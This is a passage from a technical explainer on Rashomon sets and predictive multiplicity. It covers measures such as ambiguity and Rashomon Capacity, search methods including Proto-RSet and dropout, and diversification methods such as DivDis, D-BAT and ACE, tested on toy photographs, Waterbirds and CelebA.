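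Two such heads are $w_0 + v_1$ and $w_0 + v_2$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ both perpendicular to $w_0$, so they are perpendicular to each other when $v_1 \cdot v_2 = -|w_0|^2$. The shortest way to give $k$ heads this property is to arrange the vectors $v$ like the corners of a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for three heads, a tetrahedron for four), which takes heads of squared length $k|w_0|^2$. Under the cap $R$, the number of heads is therefore at most

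$$k \le \frac{R^2}{|w_0|^2},$$

and it also cannot exceed $d - r + 1$, because the free directions have no room for more. In the toy example with $R = 1$, the limit is two. Raising $R^2$ to 1.5 allows a third head, although the photographs and their labels are the same as before.

Perpendicular heads can also agree on every input of interest. The face-reader $(1,0,0)$ and the word-reader $(0,1,0)$ are one perpendicular pair that fits the toy labels. Another is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0.707)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-0.707)$, which give identical scores to every photograph, matching or mismatched, and differ only on robots. Teney and colleagues describe the same problem for whole networks. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and models whose gradients differ only in directions that leave this part make the same predictions on every natural image. They therefore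 add a second constraint that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural data vary, estimated from unlabelled examples. In the toy case, a few unlabelled mismatched photographs would show that expression and lettering can vary separately, and a collection without robots would exclude the second pair.

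## Measuring the set by optimization, approximation and sampling

The volume of a Rashomon set depends on the units of the features, so most practical measures compare its members' predictions instead. For linear heads, the set has infinitely many members, so the comparison requires a search, and a poor search may find only a fraction of the disagreement between them.

### Four measures on five pictures

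Write $p_h(x)$ for the probability of the positive class that head $h$ gives to input $x$, and $c_h(x)$ for the class it picks, which is positive when $p_h(x)$ is above one half. For a baseline $h_0$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the two measures of Marx and colleagues are

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{h \in \hat R_\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[c_h(x_j) \ne c_{h_0}(x_j)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \hat R_\varepsilon} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[c_h(x_j) \ne c_{h_0}(x_j)],$$

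where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum, which for discrepancy requires a single head to do all the contradicting.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* adds the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any near-optimal model gives to an input:

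$$V_\varepsilon(x) = \left[\min_{h \in \hat R_\varepsilon} p_h(x),\ \max_{h \in \hat R_\varepsilon} p_h(x)\right].$$

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure for any number of classes. Imagine drawing a head at random from the set, with probabilities $P$, and replacing its prediction with a fixed compromise $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2(p_k/q_k)$, measures how poorly $q$ stands in for a prediction $p$. Rashomon Capacity uses the best compromise for each $P$, and then the $P$ for which even the best compromise does worst:

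$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{KL}(h(x)\,\|\,q),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that $h$ gives to $x$. The result is 1 if all heads make the same prediction. It equals the number of classes if, for every class, some head is certain that $x$ belongs to it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the set contains only three heads. The baseline is the best head, head A relies mostly on expression, and head B relies mostly on lettering. The probabilities in this table are invented.

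| Picture | Best head | Head A | Head B | Viable range | Contradicts the best head | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93–0.97 | neither | 1.00 |
| Smiling, SAD | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10–0.90 | B | 1.44 |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.80 | B | 1.21 |
| Half-smile, no word | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48–0.55 | A | 1.00 |
| Drawing of a robot | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20–0.40 | neither | 1.02 |

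At least one head contradicts the best head on three of the five pictures, so ambiguity is 60%. Head B contradicts it on two pictures and head A on only one, so discrepancy is 40%. For the smiling face with SAD on it, the worst case for Rashomon Capacity puts half the weight on head A and half on head B. The best compromise is then a probability of one half, whose divergence from either head is 0.531 bits, so the capacity is $2^{0.531}$, or about 1.44.

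The half-smile accounts for a third of the ambiguity metric, although no head changes its probability by more than 0.04. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* includes the option of counting only probability changes of at least 0.20 as conflicts. With that threshold, the half-smile no longer counts as a conflict, and both measures are 40%.

If one head gives a picture a 90% probability of being positive and another gives it 10%, the Rashomon Capacity is 1.44. That looks small for such a large disagreement, and Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that large differences in scores can produce small values. Papers also use different scales. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) defines the measure as the exponent $C(x)$ alone, so perfect agreement is 0 instead of the original 1.

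With two classes, Rashomon Capacity depends only on the ends of the viable range, because the divergence is convex in $p$ and so no prediction between the ends can be further from the compromise than both of them. In that case it only rescales information that the range already contains. It is more useful with many classes, where a separate range for each class does not show which combinations of probabilities occur together. Hsu and Calmon prove that with $c$ classes, at most $c$ models account for the whole value at any one input. Different inputs may need different models, but a small set is often enough. On the COMPAS data, ten models chosen one at a time gave nearly the same distribution of values as all 163.

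### Searching the whole set

Marx and colleagues compute their measures by integer programming, which is optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers. To measure ambiguity, they take one input at a time and find the most accurate linear classifier that disagrees with the baseline on that input. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. Scaling up a classifier's weights does not change the classes it picks, so they fix the sum of the absolute weights at 1. If the resulting classifier's error is within the tolerance, the input counts as ambiguous. A similar program computes discrepancy by finding the near-optimal classifier that disagrees with the baseline most often.

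The solver rules out whole regions of possible weights and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best value. The answer is exact if the bounds meet, and if time runs out first, the true ambiguity or discrepancy still lies between them. On eight criminal-justice datasets, with up to about 114,000 people and around 20 features each, between 4% and 53% of people had predictions that changed depending on which model was chosen from those within one percentage point of the best error. The 44% and 17% for COMPAS come from this search. The 17% was measured on the training data, and the same classifier disagreed with the baseline on 15% of people in the test data.

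Frozen representations often have thousands of coordinates instead of 20, but part of the problem is easier because the labels are usually separable. If the tolerance allows no mistakes, computing ambiguity doesn't require 0-or-1 variables. It is enough to check, for each target input, whether some head classifies every labelled example correctly and gives the target the opposite sign from the baseline's. This check is a linear program, or a convex problem if the length of the weights is capped. Discrepancy still needs integer variables, because a single head has to reverse as many predictions as possible.

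When the tolerance applies to a convex loss, finding the viable range is a convex problem too. For each input $x$, one solves

$$\max_w\ w \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(w) \le L^{*} + \varepsilon,$$

where $L^{*}$ is the lowest loss, and then the same problem with a minimum. Converting the two scores to probabilities gives the ends of the range, exact up to the solver's precision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* warns that near-optimal models need not reach every value inside the range. Linear heads with a convex loss do reach all of them, because their Rashomon set is connected.

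The paper instead fixes a probability $p$, finds the lowest loss of any head that gives $x$ at least that probability, and checks whether this loss is within the tolerance. The requirement is a linear constraint, $w \cdot x \ge \log(p/(1-p))$, so the problem stays convex. The method gives the exact ambiguity if the probabilities tried include those at which a conflict begins. The experiments used a fixed grid of 11 probabilities, so the published figures may be somewhat low. If the set is defined by a criterion other than the loss, such as how well a model ranks people by risk, the method gives only a lower bound.

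If the penalty is on the squared length of $w$, any part of $w$ perpendicular to $x$ and all the labelled vectors adds to the penalty without changing any relevant score, so the extreme heads have no such part. With 20 labels, each of these problems therefore has at most 21 unknowns, whether the representation has 1,000 coordinates or 100,000. Ten thousand target inputs would take 20,000 small fits, which an ordinary computer can easily run. There is rarely a good reason to use a rougher estimate of the range for linear heads on frozen features.

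Discrepancy under a loss tolerance is harder to compute because the problem combines integer variables with a curved constraint. The paper's algorithm replaces the curved loss with a set of tangent planes, uses an integer-programming solver to find a candidate head, and adds another plane whenever that head's true loss exceeds the tolerance. The algorithm also gives an exact answer if it runs to the end.

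With a tolerance of 1% and conflicts defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points, the results for three of the paper's seven datasets were:

| Dataset | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnea data, for almost every person, some near-optimal model could change the estimate, but no single model changed the estimates of more than about one person in 80. Two rival concepts would produce a different pattern. A single model, the word-reader, disagrees with the face-reader on every mismatched photograph, so discrepancy on the target data would be at least as high as the mix rate. High ambiguity with low discrepancy is therefore poor evidence of a rival concept that matters for many inputs.

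The paper also reports that ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% on artificial two-class data as the classes overlapped more. This fits the lack of conflict on matching photographs in the HAPPY/SAD case.

### The ellipsoid and Proto-RSet

The ellipsoid from the quadratic approximation replaces all these optimisation problems with a formula. For logistic loss the formula is approximate and can err in either direction, but one can check it by computing the true loss of the head at the end of the range. If that loss is within the tolerance, the head belongs to the set and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the range.

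Donnelly and colleagues used this approximation to build Proto-RSet, a tool for prototypical-part networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes, such as the wing of a particular bird. In these networks, a large image network called the backbone turns the image into features. The next layer computes one similarity score per prototype, taken from the part of the image that matches it best, and a last layer turns these scores into class probabilities. Proto-RSet fixes the backbone and the prototypes, so the similarity scores are a frozen representation and training the last layer is multiclass logistic regression. The tool finds the best last layer and approximates the set of nearly optimal ones with an ellipsoid around it. This set usually includes all last layers whose loss is at most 10% above the lowest.

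Memory is the main obstacle. With 200 classes and 10 prototypes per class, connecting all 2,000 prototypes to every class takes 400,000 weights, and the Hessian has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues put this at 5.12 terabytes. They reduce it to 128 megabytes by letting each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights. Both figures seem to be in bits rather than bytes, since 32-bit numbers would need 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes, but the 40,000-fold saving is correct either way. The restriction excludes models whose last layer treats resemblance to one kind of bird as direct evidence against another. Their appendix gives a way to sample from the unrestricted set without storing the full Hessian.

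The researchers tested the tool on pictures of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Tuning each original network took 72 hours of processor time. Computing the ellipsoid afterwards took less than 20 minutes in each of the 18 settings.

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. Geometrically, this cuts the ellipsoid with the plane $w_j = 0$. The cross-section is another, lower-dimensional ellipsoid, so a user can go on removing prototypes in the same way. The other weights can adjust to compensate: in one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. The general formula for the range of scores, applied to a single weight, shows when a removal is possible. The plane meets the ellipsoid only if

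$$|\hat w_j| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

If it doesn't, the tool rejects the request. Users can also set a minimum weight for a prototype, but this cuts off part of the ellipsoid, so the remaining set is no longer an ellipsoid. The tool then has to solve a convex optimization problem to find a suitable model.

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training picture of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned prototypes that matched the squares instead of the birds. The researchers asked people recruited online to find and remove these prototypes. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who found too few or removed more than two prototypes from pictures without a square. The results therefore describe the other 31, who did the task reasonably well.

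These 31 participants removed 81 prototypes on average, although the researchers had counted only 27 that were clearly about the squares. Validation accuracy still fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The task took 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computation by the tool. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network, took 93.7 minutes to process the same removals, and its effect on accuracy varied widely. A simpler method, which retrains only the last layer with a penalty on the unwanted prototypes, took 8.4 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but it did not guarantee that those prototypes' weights reached zero. The researchers had raised the tolerance to 20% for this study because they reasoned that the squares made the training loss a less accurate guide to performance.

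In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, a network used 21 prototypes. The researchers judged that ten of them either focused on something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The tool removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%, but it did not allow the tenth to be removed. When the researchers deleted that prototype by hand and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They then added 25 candidate prototypes taken at random from the training images. This let them remove all ten original targets, plus nine new prototypes that focused on the background, while matching the original network's accuracy. The tenth prototype was therefore needed with the original 21 but not for the task itself, because changing the frozen representation made acceptable classifiers without it possible.

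Donnelly and colleagues write that Proto-RSet guarantees performance on the training set, and that a failed search proves no suitable model exists. Both claims are only as reliable as the quadratic approximation of the loss, and neither the paper nor its appendix compares the ellipsoid with the true loss. The evidence is indirect. Test accuracy held up after as many as 100 random prototype removals, and the one refusal to remove a prototype that they examined was justified. But the approximation is most accurate near the best last layer, and many removals can lead far from it. A direct check would be to refit the last layer without the prototype and compare the lowest loss with the tolerance, which is easy because the refitting problem is convex.

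### Perturbing a trained model

The Rashomon set of a whole network has no such simple shape, so researchers usually start from a trained network and change its weights. Hsu and Calmon use adversarial weight perturbation, taking gradient steps that raise the probability of a given class for a given input until the loss exceeds the tolerance. On three tabular datasets and one image dataset, this gave higher estimates of Rashomon Capacity than training networks from different random starting weights. The estimate is a lower bound, because a search that starts from one network may miss others within the tolerance that give the class a higher probability.

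Even for a linear head, plain gradient steps can underestimate how far a score can move within the set. They move the weights along $x$, but the most efficient direction is $H^{-1}x$, which moves the weights more in directions where the loss is flat. In the toy example with $\lambda = \varepsilon = 0.01$, the score of a smiling face with no word on it, $(1,0,0)$, can move by up to 1.10 from its value under the best head within the ellipsoid. Steps along $x$ leave the set after changing the score by 0.83. Hsu and Calmon give a separate, exact version of the perturbation for logistic regression.

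A much faster method uses dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* applies it after training. Each weight is multiplied by a random number, either 0 or 1 (Bernoulli dropout) or a number close to 1 (Gaussian dropout), and the altered network counts if its loss is still within the tolerance. For ridge regression with suitably standardised features, the paper proves that Bernoulli dropout at rate $p$ stays in the Rashomon set with probability at least

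$$1 - \frac{(1+\lambda)\,p\,M}{\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the squared length of the weights. With $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and almost no penalty, switching off 1% of the weights succeeds at least 90% of the time.

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer on six tabular datasets. Per model, Gaussian dropout was about 29 to 306 times faster than retraining. On the four datasets small enough for adversarial perturbation, dropout was over 1,000 times faster than perturbation but found less multiplicity. According to the paper, all three methods underestimate multiplicity.

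Dropout multiplies the weights of a linear head, so it cannot change a weight of zero. The best toy head ignores the robot coordinate, so every dropout version of it gives the robot drawing a score of zero, although near-optimal heads give it scores from −1.41 to 1.41. Bernoulli dropout would also find no multiplicity on the mismatched photographs, where the exact scores range from −2 to 2. It can only keep or delete the weights on expression and lettering, and deleting either one raises the loss by far more than the tolerance. A real representation has many small weights, so dropout should miss less of the multiplicity there.

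High dimension limits any method that relies on random members of the set, even one that samples the set perfectly. After a change of coordinates, the ellipsoid becomes a ball, and the score at a given input depends only on position along one direction. Along any chosen direction, a random point in a 1,000-dimensional ball is typically only about 3% of the way from the centre to the edge, and the most extreme of 100 such points is about 8% of the way. A hundred uniformly sampled heads would cover less than a tenth of the range of scores at a typical input, whereas two convex fits would find the whole range.

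### Why retraining finds so little

The most common method is to retrain the model with different random seeds and compare the results. The seed can determine the starting weights, the order of the examples and any dropout during training. Every acceptable run is a member of the set, so this gives a valid lower bound, but for a convex head the bound can be almost zero even when the set is large.

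The logistic loss with a penalty on squared length has exactly one minimum, and training is designed to find it, so different seeds change only the path to it. Outside the span of the labelled vectors, only the penalty acts, and each step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies that part of the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, 10,000 steps shrink any initial difference between two runs in that part to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size. In the toy example, every run would give the mismatched photographs a score of almost zero. The runs would agree because the optimiser works well, but someone who measured the spread across them would conclude that the labels determine how these photographs are classified, even though the set contains heads that classify them in opposite ways.

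Without a penalty, the spread outside the span can be larger but is no more informative, because it depends on the starting weights and not on the labels. Plain gradient descent on the unpenalized loss never changes the part of the weights outside the span, so that part keeps its starting value in every run. Heads that all start from zero will agree perfectly on inputs outside the span, and heads with large random starting weights will disagree a great deal.

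Refitting a penalised head to random subsets of the labelled examples does not solve this problem either. The best head for any subset lies in the span of that subset's vectors, so it also gives the mismatched toy photographs a score of zero.

Marx and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts can miss. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, varying the type and strength of the penalty, which should produce more varied models than changing the random seed. Among the models within the tolerance, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the full search. They conclude that this approach can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

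Retraining can also miss multiplicity in small neural networks. In the dropout experiments, retraining found viable ranges and ambiguity close to zero on the bank-marketing and mammography data, where dropout found considerable multiplicity. One difficulty was that few retrained networks fell inside the Rashomon set. In one comparison with a tolerance of 0.004, fewer than 3% did, against more than 70% of the networks made with Gaussian dropout. The paper also compared the two methods on logistic regression and found that they reached largely overlapping weights. The paper's interpretation is that they explore a small class of models about equally well, but the overlap could also mean that both methods stayed near the single best head.

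The number of near-optimal models found, and how much they disagree, also depends on which random choices vary between runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout pattern within each group. They then counted how many networks in each group came close to the best accuracy. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks, but these disagreed more with one another. Varying the data order or the dropout pattern generally produced more near-optimal networks, with more consistent predictions.

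The number of near-optimal runs therefore doesn't reliably show how much their predictions conflict, and two laboratories could report different multiplicity for the same data because they randomised different things. Apicella and colleagues studied whole networks, where different starting weights can lead to different solutions. For a penalised linear head trained to convergence, none of the three sources of randomness would make much difference, and the size of the set would have to be measured with one of the searches that look for disagreement directly.

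## Experiments with several concepts planted in the same labels

A search of the Rashomon set can find a head that contradicts the best one, but it doesn't show whether that head tracks anything a person would recognise. To test this, researchers build datasets with known rival concepts. They make two or more features agree on every labelled example, train several models on those examples, and test each model on data where the features vary separately. If a model scores close to 100% against labels based on one feature and about 50% against labels based on another, it has learned the first.

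Training several models with standard methods rarely finds the different planted concepts, because the models tend to learn the same easy feature. Several groups have therefore added a penalty for similarity between models. Their methods measure similarity differently, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

### Pushing gradients apart

Teney and colleagues compare models by their input gradients. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty at a training image $x$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients,

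$$\frac{(\nabla f_1(x) \cdot \nabla f_2(x))^2}{|\nabla f_1(x)|^2\,|\nabla f_2(x)|^2},$$

which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. The justification is statistical. If we add a little random noise to the image, each model's output shifts in proportion to the noise along its gradient. For Gaussian noise, the components along perpendicular directions are independent, so the shift in one output carries no information about the shift in the other.

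The second penalty is the squared distance between a gradient and its projection onto the directions in which natural images vary, $|\mathrm{proj}(\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x)|^2$. The projection is computed from unlabelled images, using either principal components or a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus both penalties.

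They tested the method on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment and a vehicle. Each tile shows one of two classes, such as a 0 or a 1, or a car or a truck. In the training images, all four tiles match the label. In each of the four test sets, only one tile matches the label and the other three vary at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test set.

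| Training | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50.0 | about 50 | 50.0 |
| Eight models, both penalties | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on data like the test set | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

A model trained in the ordinary way used only a few pixels of the digit. Together, the eight constrained models recovered all four tiles, and after fine-tuning they performed nearly as well as the same kind of model trained on the correct tile alone. Fine-tuning drops the penalties and assigns each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there. The other models receive random values in place of that pixel, so the models cannot drift back to the same tile.

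With the gradient penalty alone, eight models did no better than chance on anything but the digit, and 1,024 models averaged only 71.9% over the four tests, because each one picked out a few isolated pixels. With both penalties, four models were enough to find all the tiles. Results got worse beyond 24 models, which fits the researchers' estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions.

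These scores are a best case in two ways. Each comes from the model that did best on that test set, so the models were selected using the test labels. The unlabelled images also included every combination of tiles, and the method would probably do worse if mismatched combinations were rare. In the toy photographs with a mix rate of 10%, the direction in which expression and lettering move together accounts for 90% of the variance, and the direction in which they differ accounts for 10%. Teney and colleagues kept enough principal components to cover about 85% of the variance in the collages. By that standard, the method would keep only the first component for the photographs and discard the only direction that separates a face-reader from a word-reader.

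In the main experiment, small networks learned directly from pixels. An appendix repeats it with features from a frozen ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Ordinary training again found only the digit, with an average of 62.6%. With both penalties, the average reached 85.8% in one configuration, against a ceiling of 95.1%. The pretrained network's weights never changed, so its features must already have carried information about all four tiles.

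This result is encouraging for work on frozen features, but the setup was fairly easy. The features came from an intermediate layer that keeps an 8 × 8 map of the image, so each tile had its own quarter of the map. A network's final feature vector usually averages over positions, which would mix the tiles. The heads also had a hidden layer, so the result may not hold for linear heads.

### Pushing predictions apart

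One can instead compare models by their answers on unlabelled target data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method of this kind called DivDis. It trains several linear heads on one shared network, and the network's weights change along with the heads. Each step takes a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples. On the source batch, every head has the usual classification loss. On the target batch, the method estimates how often each head predicts each class, and how often each pair of predictions occurs together. It then penalises the mutual information between the heads,

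$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the classes that the two heads predict. This is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. An optional term keeps the share of positives close to a chosen value, to stop a head from calling every target input positive.

Lee and colleagues considered training heads to disagree outright but decided against it, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head on the target data disagrees with it completely but uses exactly the same feature.

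D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in the same year, does ask for outright disagreement. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, set out how it works. D-BAT first trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second, separate network that must fit the source labels while minimising the average over target inputs of

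$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Both losses apply to every target input, although rival concepts usually disagree on only some of them. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, restrict the pressure to a chosen share. The user of their method, ACE, sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads and a bound of 10%, training goes as follows:

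1. Both heads learn the source labels.
2. For each target input, ACE computes the probability that the first head says 0 and the second says 1, which is $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$. It selects the 5% of inputs with the highest values.
3. It trains the first head to answer 0 on those inputs and the second to answer 1, as if these were true labels.
4. It does the same for the opposite combination with another 5% of the inputs, then ranks all the inputs again and repeats.

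The heads become more confident on the examples where they already disagree most, and nothing increases their disagreement on the other examples. The bound rises gradually from zero to its full value during training.

The HAPPY/SAD photographs show how much this difference matters. Suppose the face-reader and the word-reader are each 99% confident in every answer, and both classes and both kinds of mismatch are equally common. A method ought to find this pair, so the pair's loss should be close to zero. The table gives the loss on unlabelled photographs, calculated from the formulas. The scales differ between rows, so losses can be compared only within a row.

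| Loss of the correct pair | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a mix rate of 10%, DivDis can lower its loss by making the heads less alike than the two concepts are, and D-BAT can lower its loss by making the heads disagree about matching photographs. ACE has the same problem if the bound is too high. With 1,000 photographs, 100 of them mismatched, a bound of 50% makes ACE treat 400 matching photographs as mismatched.

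Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two heads. The correct pair minimizes ACE's loss exactly when the bound for each combination of answers is no higher than its true frequency. It minimizes D-BAT's loss only at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis's loss only when the concepts are statistically independent in the target data, which means a mix rate of 50% if the classes are balanced. They also note that such a guarantee is necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary training meets this condition because the correct pair fits the source labels perfectly, but two copies of the face-reader fit them perfectly too.

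### The effect of the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues had already found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT, and proved it for a simple case. They use the "spurious ratio", which is 1 minus the mix rate. Their inputs are points in a square, and the labelled points lie in two opposite quarters, where horizontal and vertical position imply the same label. The first head is a linear classifier that uses vertical position, and the second should use horizontal position. D-BAT finds the right second head at a mix rate of 100%, when the concepts disagree on every unlabelled point. At 50%, it returns the exact reverse of the first head, so it gets the labelled points wrong. The DivDis loss gives the right second head at 50%, but at 100% it gives a diagonal boundary halfway between the two concepts.

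The image experiments paired handwritten digits with cars and trucks and trained small networks from scratch. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value, and adjusting the penalty weight did not make up the loss. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the rival feature was gender. D-BAT got 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%, while a version of DivDis got 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. Both fell to about 74% at a mix rate of zero, where the unlabelled data cannot distinguish the concepts. The CelebA experiments did not cover mix rates between zero and 50%, where rare mismatches would be hardest for a method to handle.

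Daniels and colleagues tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on six datasets with two concepts each: a grid of points, two sets of paired images, CelebA, a set of bird photographs and a set of sentence pairs. In the sentence pairs, the label says whether one sentence contradicts the other, and in the source data contradictions always contain a negation word. They measured accuracy on both concepts relative to ordinary training.

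ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as Benoit and colleagues had found. D-BAT's median score was low throughout. Daniels and colleagues think this is because D-BAT needs its first model to learn one concept cleanly, and in several datasets neither concept is much easier to learn than the other.

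The version of ACE with the low bound got worse as the mix rate rose, even though its assumption still held. This is probably because it requires the heads to disagree on only a tenth of the inputs. If the concepts disagree on all of them, training doesn't push the heads to disagree on the other nine tenths, so a cautious bound can also hurt performance.

ACE users can estimate the bound by training with several values and choosing the highest one before the held-out loss rises sharply. This gave a strong signal on the artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs. Daniels and colleagues concede that their cut-off was somewhat ad hoc, that they chose it knowing the true mix rates and test results, and that the procedure takes many training runs. ACE also has two ways of filling its quotas, one for data where the two kinds of mismatch are about equally common and one for data where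 they are not. The choice between them strongly affected the results. Someone with only unlabelled photographs would not know that, in CelebA, one kind makes up 49% of the target data and the other 1%.

### Waterbirds and the cost of choosing a head

The most common test on realistic images is Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The label is the kind of bird, and the background matches it in all but 240 of the 4,795 original training images. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 so that the background always matched, and scored each method by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A model trained in the ordinary way got 7.0%, far below guessing, because it relied on the background. Two independently trained models got 34.8%, and DivDis got 82.4%.

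The target data suit DivDis unusually well. Daniels and colleagues report that the bird and background are mismatched in half of the target images, the rate expected if the two were independent. Target data with few mismatches would be a harder and perhaps more realistic test.

Daniels and colleagues used the original version, including the 240 exceptions, to see how well the methods work when the correlation is incomplete. They trained two heads on the bird labels and used test labels to decide which to count as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier.

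| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

ACE with the right bound and DivDis recognise birds about equally well, but ACE leads by 18 points on the second concept, the background. This lead makes little difference to someone who wants only the bird classifier. It matters a lot if the purpose is to show a person what else the labels could have meant, because a head that follows the background only 73% of the time illustrates that concept poorly. D-BAT improved greatly, to 89.6% and 91.8%, when one head could learn from background labels instead, but this requires someone to have already identified the second concept.

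Training the heads with any of these methods does not show which one the labeller wanted, so DivDis adds a second stage called disambiguation. By default, it takes the true labels of the 16 target inputs on which the heads differ most and selects the head that gets the most right. On images that pair digits with vehicles, one label was enough with this choice of inputs, while randomly chosen inputs required about 32. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that added 128 target labels to ordinary training.

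Random labelling is wasteful when the mix rate is low, since most of the labels go to inputs on which the heads agree. At a mix rate of 10%, it takes 29 random labels to have a 95% chance of including even one mismatch. Lee and colleagues also prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to identify the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. For a perfect face-reader and a perfect word-reader at a mix rate of 10%, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and the formula asks for 877 labels where 29 would do. It is a safe upper limit and a bad guide to the budget.

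Two papers reach different conclusions about whether DivDis can be tuned without target labels. Lee and colleagues found on Waterbirds and CelebA that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide to performance on the target data. Daniels and colleagues found almost no correlation between DivDis's held-out source loss and its target performance. The results probably differ because of the data. Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds test used the original source set, which contains 240 exceptions to the correlation between bird and background, and a classifier that relies on the background gets those wrong. When the correlation is complete, such a classifier gets every source example right, so a source score can't reveal that it relies on the background.

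### The pretrained network matters as much as the penalty

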